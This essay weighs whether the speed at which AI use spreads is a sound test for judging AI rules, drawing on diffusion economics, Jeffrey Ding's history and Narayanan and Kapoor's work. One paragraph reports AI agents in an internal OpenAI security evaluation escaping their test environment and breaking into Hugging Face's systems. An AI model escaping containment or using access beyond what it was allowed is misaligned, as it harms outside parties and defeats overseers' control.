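# Is speed of diffusion a sound yardstick for judging AI governance?

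## What diffusion is and what it would mean to judge rules by it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a population or an economy. Economists have measured it since the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches charted how American farmers took up hybrid corn, and they have mostly found it slow and very uneven. Some writers now want to put it at the centre of AI policy. During the Biden administration, Schneider and Mittelsteadt urged American policymakers in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* to adopt "a diffusion-centric AI policy", arguing that a country gains more from putting AI to work in firms, schools and public offices than from a laboratory lead that rivals can copy. Their argument is easily extended into a test for rules, under which good AI governance is whatever lets beneficial use spread fastest.

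AI governance, in the broad sense this test needs, includes laws and regulations, technical standards, liability (who pays when a system does harm), public investment in things like training and open data, and the rules that AI companies and their customers set for themselves. All of these can change how fast people adopt AI, and more law does not always slow adoption. For example, the American ESIGN Act of 2000 helped online commerce grow by giving electronic signatures legal force.

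### From invention to diffusion

That example comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also distinguish four stages in a technology's move from the laboratory into the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Application (they call it innovation) turns a method into a product, such as a program that drafts discharge letters for hospitals. Adoption is one hospital's decision to use the program. Diffusion is the rise in the share of hospitals that use it.

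Diffusion is the sum of many separate choices about whether and when to adopt a technology. Hall and Khan, in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe people making these choices by weighing uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, adds that people are usually choosing between adopting now and adopting later, rather than whether to adopt at all. A government that wants faster diffusion therefore has to change what adopters expect to gain or lose by adopting now. Diffusion also changes the technology, as users find faults and new purposes and developers rework the product in response.

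The stages can run at very different speeds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both dates are probably outdated, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because the later date requires deployment as well as capability. Some of the gap may come from wording, since different framings of the same question moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

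Much of the public quarrel over "slowing AI down" concerns invention, and a person can favour slow invention and fast diffusion, or the reverse. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked for models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Someone can agree with him and still want existing models in every clinic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that almost everyone who signed a letter calling for such pacing wants better chatbots, doctors and science "and other forms of diffusion".

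Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy it, which would make diffusion the right stage to examine. An incident in July 2026 counts against applying this view too strictly. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that AI agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Adoption figures would not have registered this harm, because it came from a test inside the company.

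### The S-curve and the meaning of "faster"

Plot the share of users against time and the line usually looks like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long levelling-off. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of the population that uses the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it. The growth rate r sets how steep the S-curve is, and t0 is the midpoint, when use reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to American states and farming districts, summarizing each area's history of adoption in three numbers.

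Which country counts as faster can depend on which of those numbers is used. In an invented example, Countries A and B have the same midpoint, but A has a ceiling of 0.9 and a growth rate of 0.5 per year, while B has a ceiling of 0.5 and a growth rate of 1.0 per year. Use reaches a tenth of the ceiling when e^(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, which is ln 9 / r years before the midpoint, and nine tenths of the ceiling the same number of years after it. The climb from a tenth to nine tenths therefore takes 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.4 / r, years.

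| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Climb from 10% to 90% of its own ceiling | 8.8 years | 4.4 years |
| Fastest gain, in percentage points per year | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Use reaches 10% of the population | 4.2 years before the midpoint | 1.4 years before |
| Use reaches 40% of the population | 0.4 years before the midpoint | 1.4 years after |
| Use reaches 50% of the population | 0.4 years after the midpoint | never |

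B makes its climb in half the time, but A reaches 40% of its people about 1.8 years sooner, and on every date along the way a larger share of A's population is using the technology. A minister in either country could truthfully claim faster diffusion. Anyone who proposes to judge rules by speed has to say which of these measures counts, and the choice will often determine the ranking.

The choice is even harder early in the process, because the bottom of the S is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. Early data are enough to estimate r, but not to tell a high, distant ceiling from a low, close one. Comparing two countries in the first years of a technology therefore means guessing the upper half of each curve.

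Hybrid corn also shows that slow or limited adoption can have little to do with bad rules. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches reported that parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn land under hybrid seed by 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South came later because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Adoption reached nearly 100% in most of the Corn Belt but levelled off at roughly 30 to 60% in western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where the seed was unprofitable on dry land with poor and erratic yields. A subsidy could presumably have raised adoption there, but many farmers would then have planted seed that lost them money.

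A steep middle in the S-curve doesn't prove that adopters are getting good value. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) surveys several explanations that economists have given for the curve. In one, news of a technology spreads from users to non-users like an infection. In another, everyone knows about the technology, but costs and profits differ, so firms find it worth having at different dates. In a third, the information cascade, a few pioneers choose and the rest copy them without checking for themselves. The first two give some reason to read rapid uptake as a sign of merit, but under the third it may be a sign of herding.

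These measures count users but ignore how much each one uses the technology. The traditional measure treats a company as an adopter whether one employee has the tool or all of them do. Griliches noticed something similar on Iowa farms, where almost nobody planted their whole acreage with hybrid seed the first time. The difference can be large. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

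Once the measure includes intensity, the S-curve often fits poorly. Comin and Mestieri report an exercise that fitted logistic curves to 115 technologies across many countries. After the analysts excluded cases with too little curvature in the data and cases where the technology had become obsolete, 3,921 pairs of technology and country remained, and the logistic described 53% of them poorly. The most common reason was that the curve's ceiling kept rising. AI is likely to have the same problem, since each new generation of models adds tasks that people might hand over. The S-curve is still useful for thinking about speed, but a fitted r is a shaky basis for judging rules.

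### Aim, indicator or yardstick

Suppose a health ministry orders hospitals to test any diagnostic model on their own patients' records before relying on it, and adoption drops. How to interpret the drop depends on the role diffusion plays in the argument.

If diffusion is an aim of policy, the drop counts against the tests, and the ministry weighs it against what the tests achieved. Governments have many aims and trade them off against each other. Diffusion is an aim of China's policy in this sense, at least as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes it. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, reports that Chan contrasts China's focus on spreading AI with the United States' focus on breakthroughs.

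If diffusion is one indicator among several, the drop is a reason to investigate. The tests may take too long, or the models may be failing them, so the ministry would look at waiting times and error rates before drawing any conclusion.

If we judge by diffusion alone, the order was a bad rule because it reduced adoption, unless the tests build enough trust to push adoption higher later. Safety, fairness and privacy count only to the extent that they affect the speed of adoption.

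A real case resembles the invented one. Epic, which makes hospital record software, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A count of adopters would still have included every hospital that switched it on.

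Supporters of the yardstick can answer that they mean *beneficial* use, and that a tool which misses most of its cases is not beneficial. That is fair, but someone must then establish which uses are beneficial, and much of the judging is done before anyone measures how fast they spread. Hall treats improvements in economic and social welfare as the usual goal of innovation policy and diffusion as the means, which makes diffusion more suitable as an aim or an indicator than as a final test. The outline for a Brookings discussion on AI and growth lists frontier capability, broad diffusion and distributional outcomes as competing, sometimes overlapping definitions of success. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, would shift the argument away from speed altogether and towards a standard, independently verified record of the harms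 that AI does.

### Safety debt and correctability

A measure of speed might miss safety debt, an idea that builds on technical debt. Software engineers speak of technical debt when a shortcut taken today will be harder to fix later. Tukur (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, finds that in AI many such debts are latent and spread through tightly connected components. Safety debt applies the idea to an economy instead of a single system. It is the stock of hazards already in use that nobody has found or fixed and that will be harder to deal with later. The stock grows whenever hazards come into use faster than people clear them, and it can be large even when few accidents have been recorded. Epic's tool carried such a hazard. One of the inputs in its training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model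 was partly learning to predict what the doctor already suspected, and validation did not expose the flaw. People are also poor at guessing where the debt will lie. According to a guide on the website AI as Normal Technology, the harms of AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialized.

Correctability is a society's ability to notice a mistake in how it uses a technology and to reverse or repair it without too much harm or expense. Reversal is rare because, as Hall explains, adopters put in most of the money and learning at the outset and cannot get them back. Giving up even a disappointing technology would forfeit its benefits and recover nothing, so it tends to stay. For the same reason, there is value in waiting while the benefits are uncertain. Fads are more easily dropped, as are some medical and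 business practices in which adopters have sunk less money. Repair is often more realistic than reversal. Automated trading continued after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which it probably played a part, but regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently.

Of the three positions in dispute, Schneider and Mittelsteadt are closest to the first, which holds that rules are good to the extent that they let beneficial use spread fast. Narayanan and Kapoor represent the second. They also want wide use, but they call regulation versus diffusion a false tradeoff, and for catastrophic risks they look to resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm. The third position is that the pace of adoption should follow what people have learned about the harm it does. Torreggiani and colleagues share this position in asking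 for safeguards that keep people in control.

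## The case for judging AI rules by how fast beneficial use spreads

The case for this yardstick usually starts from history, above all the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries that used technology to overtake others economically did so by spreading a general-purpose technology (one, like electricity, that is useful in most sectors) through their whole economy, and that who invented it mattered much less. Schneider and Mittelsteadt take much of their history from him.

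### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Ding explained in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that a general-purpose technology has potential adopters in nearly every sector, so a country that spreads it well can raise productivity far beyond one industry. He thinks this brings larger gains than the path described by the "leading sector" theory, which he wrote against. That theory holds that a country rises by gaining a near-monopoly in a new, fast-growing industry.

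Spreading a new technology takes skilled people. A steam engine or a computer does little for a firm until somebody adapts it to that firm's work, and a handful of star inventors cannot do that for a whole economy. Ding therefore puts most weight on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that widen the base of engineers who can work with the technology. In the First Industrial Revolution this meant mechanics' institutes with night lectures, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science. Even with trained engineers, productivity gains arrive only after a long delay. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding said that leadership depends less on creating the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on the channels between it and places like Iowa City.

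*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, goes through his historical cases. British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped mechanization spread. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead as machine tools and interchangeable parts became common across its factories. The most telling case is Japan, which dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. The leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely and quickly through the American economy. He also tests his theory statistically on a larger group of countries, comparing their software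 engineering education with their use of computers.

On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said the book is about how technology could have produced Britain's rise, if technology was the driving force, and is not meant as a full explanation of that rise.

### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding (2023) applied the same idea to China in testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He sorted indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many measures, into two groups. The first group reflects a country's capacity to innovate, with indicators such as the quality of its top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The second has indicators that tend to accompany a capacity to spread innovations, such as links between businesses and universities. He averaged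 each country's world rankings within each group, so a lower number is better.

| | Average rank on innovation | Average rank on diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China nearly matched the United States on innovation but fell far behind on diffusion. Ding calls such a gap a diffusion deficit and thinks a country with one is less likely to keep rising. He points to the Soviet Union, whose scientific strength led analysts to overrate it after the Second World War. He also notes that in 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. He adds that in 2020–2021 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

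These figures mostly measure conditions that favour diffusion rather than its speed, and they are getting old. Ding told the senators that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, among other things. The economist Michael Spence, writing on interest.co.nz, reports that China accounted for 54% of the world's robot installations in 2024 and now has almost half of all installed robots. Its share of world manufacturing output is just over 30%, so the size of its manufacturing sector can't fully explain its share of robots. The deficit seems to have gone, at least for robots.

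### What the reviewers dispute

Drezner complains that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because a government can act on it only if it knows which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and this becomes clear late. Ding replies that researchers can make reasonable guesses from patents by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", because it says little about who loses when a technology spreads or what a government must give up to spread it. Ding partly accepts this, but answers that his job was to find out how technological revolutions change the balance of power, and he leaves it to policymakers to use his findings.

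Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which kinds of training work. Otherwise, an observer could reason circularly, seeing that a technology spread and concluding that the country's institutions must have been good. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the right arrangement, but suggests that decentralized systems may respond better when the demand for skills shifts.

David Kang's review also makes the case of Japan look less decisive. Kang argues that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States, and that it then spent decades avoiding economic reform. Ding answers that the challenge was real, because in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. This reply addresses the population argument but not the missing reforms, which could explain both Japan's stagnation and its limited use of computers.

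Victor Seow, a historian of technology, raises the most important question for anyone who wants to use diffusion as a yardstick, which is what counts as successful uptake "and according to whose metrics". Governments count uptake in their own ways, and systems that look coherent from the capital can be patchy and prone to overstatement on the ground.

Even if Ding is right, his theory gives a strong reason to care about wide use of AI but a weaker one to judge AI rules by it. In his account, a shortage of people with the right skills limits wide use, and he advised the senators to invest in community colleges, applied technology centres and field services for small businesses. He also told them that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water" and should not get in the way of sensible guardrails. The theory is also an awkward guide to welfare because it is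 about rivalry between countries, and a country can outpace its rivals in productivity while many of its own people lose out.

### From national power to AI policy

Schneider and Mittelsteadt apply Ding's history to regulation. They call diffusion "the bottleneck for success" and argue that it depends heavily on how regulations and institutions are designed. They therefore want regulators to begin by doing no harm, which means finding the rules that hold AI back for little social gain. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medical devices. The traditional process is designed for devices that stay the same after approval, but AI software keeps changing. They favour an FDA proposal to certify the organizations that write medical software, so that each update would not need its own review. They oppose licences for AI because they expect them to raise prices and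 shut out competitors while doing little for safety.

Schneider and Mittelsteadt also point to China, where regulators drafted a rule in 2023 that all training data and outputs of generative AI must be "true and accurate". Companies and academics protested that nobody could comply, and the final version asked firms only to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted internal research. The two conclude that Western countries may fall behind if their own rules are heavier. This comparison is shaky. When Schneider summarized the essay in ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, a reader objected that people in the industry described Chinese requirements on outputs as stifling.

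The two men also want safety measures, including disclosure of training data, research on detecting AI-generated content and better protection of critical infrastructure. They cite a poll in which 72% of American voters favoured slowing AI down, and their main reason for wanting governments to invest in safety is to keep such feelings from leading to harmful regulation. They grant that some of the fear is justified, but they treat safety largely as a way to keep diffusion going, which is the role it would have if AI governance were judged by speed of diffusion.

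City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution*, published in 2026, applies similar reasoning to taxes and welfare. It criticises a new group of Democratic strategists and former officials who want a plan for sharing AI's gains, arguing that there will be no gains to share unless AI first spreads widely among firms, workers and public offices. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption of generative AI could raise world output by about 7% over a decade, and argues that taxes, regulations and labour protections that discourage investment would reduce that gain. The article does not dismiss distribution but puts it second. Yet it never explains how a government would know that AI had spread far enough to start considering how to share the gains.

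Another argument is that legislators are much more likely to err by acting too soon than by waiting. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, and Kevin Frazier, who works on AI and law, make this case in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025). They argue that statutes are "sticky" because firms reorganize around them, a compliance industry grows up, and inertia keeps even bad ones in force. They give the example of bills in California and New York that applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Legislators meant to cover only the very largest models, but ordinary progress pushes more and more models above the threshold. A mistake in a big market can also affect other places. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic.

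If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want them to write three safeguards into the statute. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless evidence justifies renewing it. A sunrise clause delays its start until, for instance, the regulator has staff who can do the checking. The third is a later required review of whether the law reduced the harm it was aimed at. A supporter of fast diffusion would like these safeguards, but Dickinson and Frazier judge a rule by whether it reduces risk at an acceptable cost, not by how quickly people took up AI while it was in force.

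### Governments that count adoption

China has gone furthest in setting numerical targets for diffusion. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued a guideline for its AI Plus initiative. According to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), the guideline calls for the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals" (devices with AI built in) and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls for China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035.

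The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, notes that the plan has no guidance on how to measure penetration and leaves regions and institutions to proceed according to their own conditions. If penetration means the share of people who own a phone with AI features, ordinary phone replacement will achieve much of the target, but 90% by 2030 is extremely ambitious if it means the share of firms that have handed real tasks to agents. Local officials under a tight deadline will presumably prefer the definition that is easier to meet.

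The European Union's Digital Decade programme, which became law in 2022, calls for at least 75% of EU enterprises to use at least one of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. A firm that rents cloud storage but doesn't use AI therefore counts toward the target. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. If the share kept growing by 6.5 percentage points a year, a little over half of these firms would use AI in 2030, though linear projections are unreliable early in an S-curve, when growth is still accelerating.

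In *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*, Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl, who work on technology policy at the Washington think tank CSIS, cite China's 90% target as a reason for the United States to hurry. They think the market alone will produce too little adoption, partly because a firm that works out how to use AI creates knowledge that others can copy for free. They would have colleges train young people to install AI in local businesses and would reward the colleges with more generous federal research funding, a remedy that has little to do with deregulation.

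### A test for some, an aim for most

None of these writers and governments proposes the yardstick in full, with a named measure and a commitment to judge rules by it. Schneider and Mittelsteadt come closest, since they would screen regulations for their effect on diffusion. City Journal comes nearly as close, because it faults policies for slowing adoption and gives growth priority over other goals, at least for now.

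The rest treat diffusion as an aim. China and the EU set targets for use but keep AI regulations that serve other purposes. Goel and Pearl treat adoption as a national goal that needs public help. So do Huang and Shmooely (2025), who call it "a national imperative" in *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership*. They work for Google, which sells AI and cloud services, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence, but even they ask governments to adopt international standards for managing risk. In *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, written for Carnegie India, Kapoor and Lall (2026) borrow Ding's idea of diffusion capacity and insist on safety at every stage.

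### The argument in four premises

The yardstick therefore needs some reconstruction. Its supporters could combine the points above into an argument with four premises:

1. AI produces benefits only when people use it, so delay is costly.
2. Rules change the pace at which use spreads.
3. Someone can measure beneficial use well enough to compare one set of rules with another.
4. The harms of use show up in time, and people can then fix them.

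If all four premises hold, a government can let use spread, track how fast it spreads, and fix what goes wrong, and any rule that slows beneficial use must be bad. The argument is valid, or nearly so, so a critic must reject at least one premise.

The easiest part of the case to accept is that delay forfeits benefits. Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that without diffusion "even the most extraordinary advances will not matter" (quoted in the Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy*). The logistic curve lets us calculate the loss. If a rule moves the whole curve d years to the right and changes nothing else, everyone who would eventually use the technology loses d years of use. The total loss is the area between the old and new curves, which is K × d, where K is the ceiling, however steep the curve is. In an invented case with 100 million workers, a ceiling of 60% and a benefit of $500 per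 user per year, a six-month delay would lose 30 million years of use, worth $15 billion.

A rule can make up for the benefit lost to delay if it makes the technology better. Suppose that without the rule, the technology would provide the equivalent of ten years of use at the ceiling before something replaces it. With a six-month delay, it provides nine and a half. The rule breaks even if it raises the benefit of each remaining year by 0.5 / 9.5, or a little over 5%, for example by preventing errors. Measuring only speed leaves this gain out. Supporters of the yardstick therefore need a reason to think the gain is small, and the one they offer is that people can fix harms as they appear.

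It is also plausible that rules affect the pace of use. The Harvard JOLT Digest, an online law publication, describes an American regulation that requires truckers to set out warning triangles near a stopped truck. A driverless truck has nobody to set them out, however safe it is. The article itself judges a law by whether it fulfils its intended purpose. But some rules speed up adoption. Kapoor and Lall describe a government office that tries out an AI assistant and finds a month later that staff still follow the old procedure, partly because supervisors worry about who will answer for mistakes. A clear rule on responsibility might help such an office more than repealing a rule would. City Journal expects the main constraints to be energy, data centres and capital, and most AI-specific rules have little to do with those.

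Measuring beneficial use is harder, and the advocates have given it the least thought. Neither the Noema essay nor City Journal names a measure. Kapoor and Lall at least offer a better unit to count, the "use case", by which they mean a particular improvement for a particular kind of person. They would count only use cases that work reliably in daily operation, not pilots or demonstrations. One of their examples is a service in the Indian state of Maharashtra that lets farmers ask aloud, in Marathi or Hindi, for advice on weather, crops and markets. A ministry can easily count the farmers who call, but to learn whether the advice improved their harvests, it would have to compare them with similar farmers who didn't get it.

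Dickinson and Frazier offer the best support for the belief that society can fix harms afterwards, because they describe a system that already does this. Under the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, people who suffer harm can sue. If a chatbot's maker keeps publishing known falsehoods about someone, defamation law can apply to the company without a new statute. If an autonomous machine injures someone, courts can consider whether its design was defective. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have foreseen, and the law adjusts as those facts accumulate. The system works best when victims know they have been harmed and can trace the harm to a particular company, and when money can make up for it.

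### Why a single number appeals

Part of the appeal of judging AI rules by how fast beneficial use spreads is political, because officials have a standing reason to worry more about the harm they allow than about the benefit they delay. When an AI system injures someone, there is a victim, perhaps a lawsuit, and an official who has to explain why nobody prevented it, whereas the people who would have gained from a system delayed by a rule usually never find out. Critics of slow drug approval have long made the same complaint. Dickinson and Frazier add that voters reward visible action, so legislators can look brave for acting fast and negligent for holding back.

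A published adoption figure would create pressure in the opposite direction. If use of AI in a country's clinics stalls while it climbs next door, a journalist or an opposition politician can ask the health minister why. Schneider and Mittelsteadt also worry that established firms and professions may use safety as a pretext to protect themselves from competition, and the figure would help with this too. Outsiders may find it hard to tell from a rule's text whether it is meant to protect the public or the incumbents, but they can at least see that use has stopped growing and demand a justification.

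## The case for treating wide use as a goal but not as the test

Demanding an explanation whenever use stops growing assumes that use ought to keep growing. Narayanan and Kapoor think whether it should depends on what people are using AI for. They do favour diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference that shares its title with the essay, Narayanan condensed his advice to policymakers into "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Later in 2025 he and Kapoor signed a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In the statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its strengths and dangers by using it, but they say they are not recommending "ramming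 AI into everything as fast as possible".

### Rules that speed adoption and rules that freeze it

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation versus diffusion a false tradeoff because a rule can speed up or slow down adoption, depending on its design. Besides the ESIGN Act, they cite small drones. Nobody was sure how liability law applied to drones until 2016, when the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly, and industries found new uses for drones. These counts are weak evidence that the rule increased drone use, because requiring registration and certification raises both numbers whether or not people fly more. But clear rules could plausibly increase adoption, since a company that can't tell who would pay for a crash has a good reason to wait.

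They think a similar rule could work in AI. News publishers have material that would improve chatbots, but they distrust AI companies and can't bargain with them as a group. As a result, many deals so far have been exploitative. If a regulator oversaw compulsory negotiations, publishers might license more.

Other rules hold adoption back by fixing categories too early. A law may label a whole field, such as welfare, as high-risk, even though an AI system that only reads scanned forms needs much less scrutiny than one that decides who gets a benefit. A law may also divide decisions into automated and not automated. An office whose system passes doubtful cases to a person could then face the same paperwork as one whose system decides every case, so it would gain nothing by adding that safeguard.

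Narayanan and Kapoor say these arguments support more flexible regulation, not less regulation. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reads them as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the one California's governor vetoed in 2024, and not laws against present harms like deepfakes. But the parts of their advice are hard to combine. The drone rules helped because they let firms plan ahead, whereas a flexible rule leaves firms unsure what the regulator will require next year.

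Governments also have to decide how quickly to adopt AI themselves. New York City released a chatbot, apparently without enough testing, and it made headlines by telling businesses to break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of haste damages a government's legitimacy and people's trust in it. They also warn against waiting too long, because people who struggle with tax and welfare rules already turn to commercial chatbots, which are less accountable than a public service would be. In New York's case, any loss of trust would have appeared in adoption figures only later, and perhaps only in another department's figures.

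### Why slow adoption in medicine can be a good sign

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for the slow adoption of newer methods. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee every condition it will be used in, a problem that hospitals using Epic's sepsis tool encountered.

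In medicine, this caution affects some uses much more than others. The guide on the website AI as Normal Technology discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, sometimes for tasks as routine as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think second opinions are worth exploring, because even an unreliable tool can catch mistakes. They don't want doctors to leave the decision to the chatbot, and they credit malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices with preventing this. A single adoption rate for medicine would combine all these uses, and it would rise if doctors abandoned this caution.

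On this view, slow adoption is a good sign when the delay produces knowledge. In a keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. No amount of computing can replace them, and a health service that skipped them would get treatments to patients sooner without knowing which ones worked. Other delays produce no knowledge, as with American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, because the institutions responsible have failed to modernize it. Narayanan accepts that regulation often bars productive uses of AI, in many cases for good reasons, and that governments will have to modify it before those uses can spread.

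Caution may even help a company beat its competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo was careful about deployment and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla's outcome was still undecided, with lawsuits pending. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in the companies' success. Four companies are too few to establish that, but Cruise's loss of its licence shows one direct way that poor safety can slow growth.

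### What they would judge rules by instead

Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution are meant to deal with harm in advance, while liability and resilience deal with it once it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are too hard to identify before deployment for the first two to work well. They still want governments to act early, but mostly to prepare, by building early-warning systems, requiring companies to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the defences of likely targets. A resilient society suffers less when an AI system fails, and a shock such as the theft of a powerful model is less likely to harm it at all.

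They also want policy to reduce uncertainty. Researchers know little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and the main database of AI incidents draws on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore consider how any AI policy affects evidence gathering, as well as its benefits and risks. Releasing models for anyone to download, for example, makes it easier for outside researchers to study the dangers but harder for companies to watch for misuse.

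This standard would change the verdict on the invented health ministry that ordered hospitals to test diagnostic models on their own patients' records. Suppose two countries issue such an order, and adoption drops by the same amount in both. In one, hospitals publish their results, and others learn which models fail and on which patients. In the other, each hospital files its results away. The order that leads to publication is much better when judged by the evidence it produces, even though the two are equally bad when judged by speed.

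In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer policies that will do good, or at least no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong. Most of their proposals for resilience meet this condition, but they admit that some don't. For example, encouraging open models and competition would spread the means of defence if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend encouraging both cautiously and being ready to change course.

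The standard has no measure as easy to publish as an adoption rate. A minister can claim that almost any programme builds resilience, and the claim may go untested until something goes badly wrong.

### Does the argument need AI to be slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to watch the adoption rate as a sign of danger. They call it "a key metric to track" because regulators might be unable to intervene in time if people adopted AI very quickly in high-stakes work. As of April 2025, they had seen no example of this.

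In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful ones. A hospital that buys a prediction tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, whereas a doctor can just open a chatbot. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The figure for doctors is very hard to reconcile with the 12% in the American Medical Association's survey, and the two studies presumably measured different things. But the objection doesn't depend on the higher figure. A doctor who privately consults a general-purpose chatbot can bypass the hospital's checks on the tools it buys, which leaves liability and professional codes as the main safeguards.

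The two sides also interpret the early growth of chatbots differently. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* treats ChatGPT's reaching 100 million users within two months as a clear example of fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these were curious people trying something new, and that the next 100 million took about a year. People gained access almost instantly but were slower to change their habits. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, fewer than 1% of users were using ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after those models were released.

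AI's abilities have grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In the Asterisk statement, both camps predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast has already failed in mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and AI has solved many more open problems since. The critique also argues that events have disproved, or soon will disprove, Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

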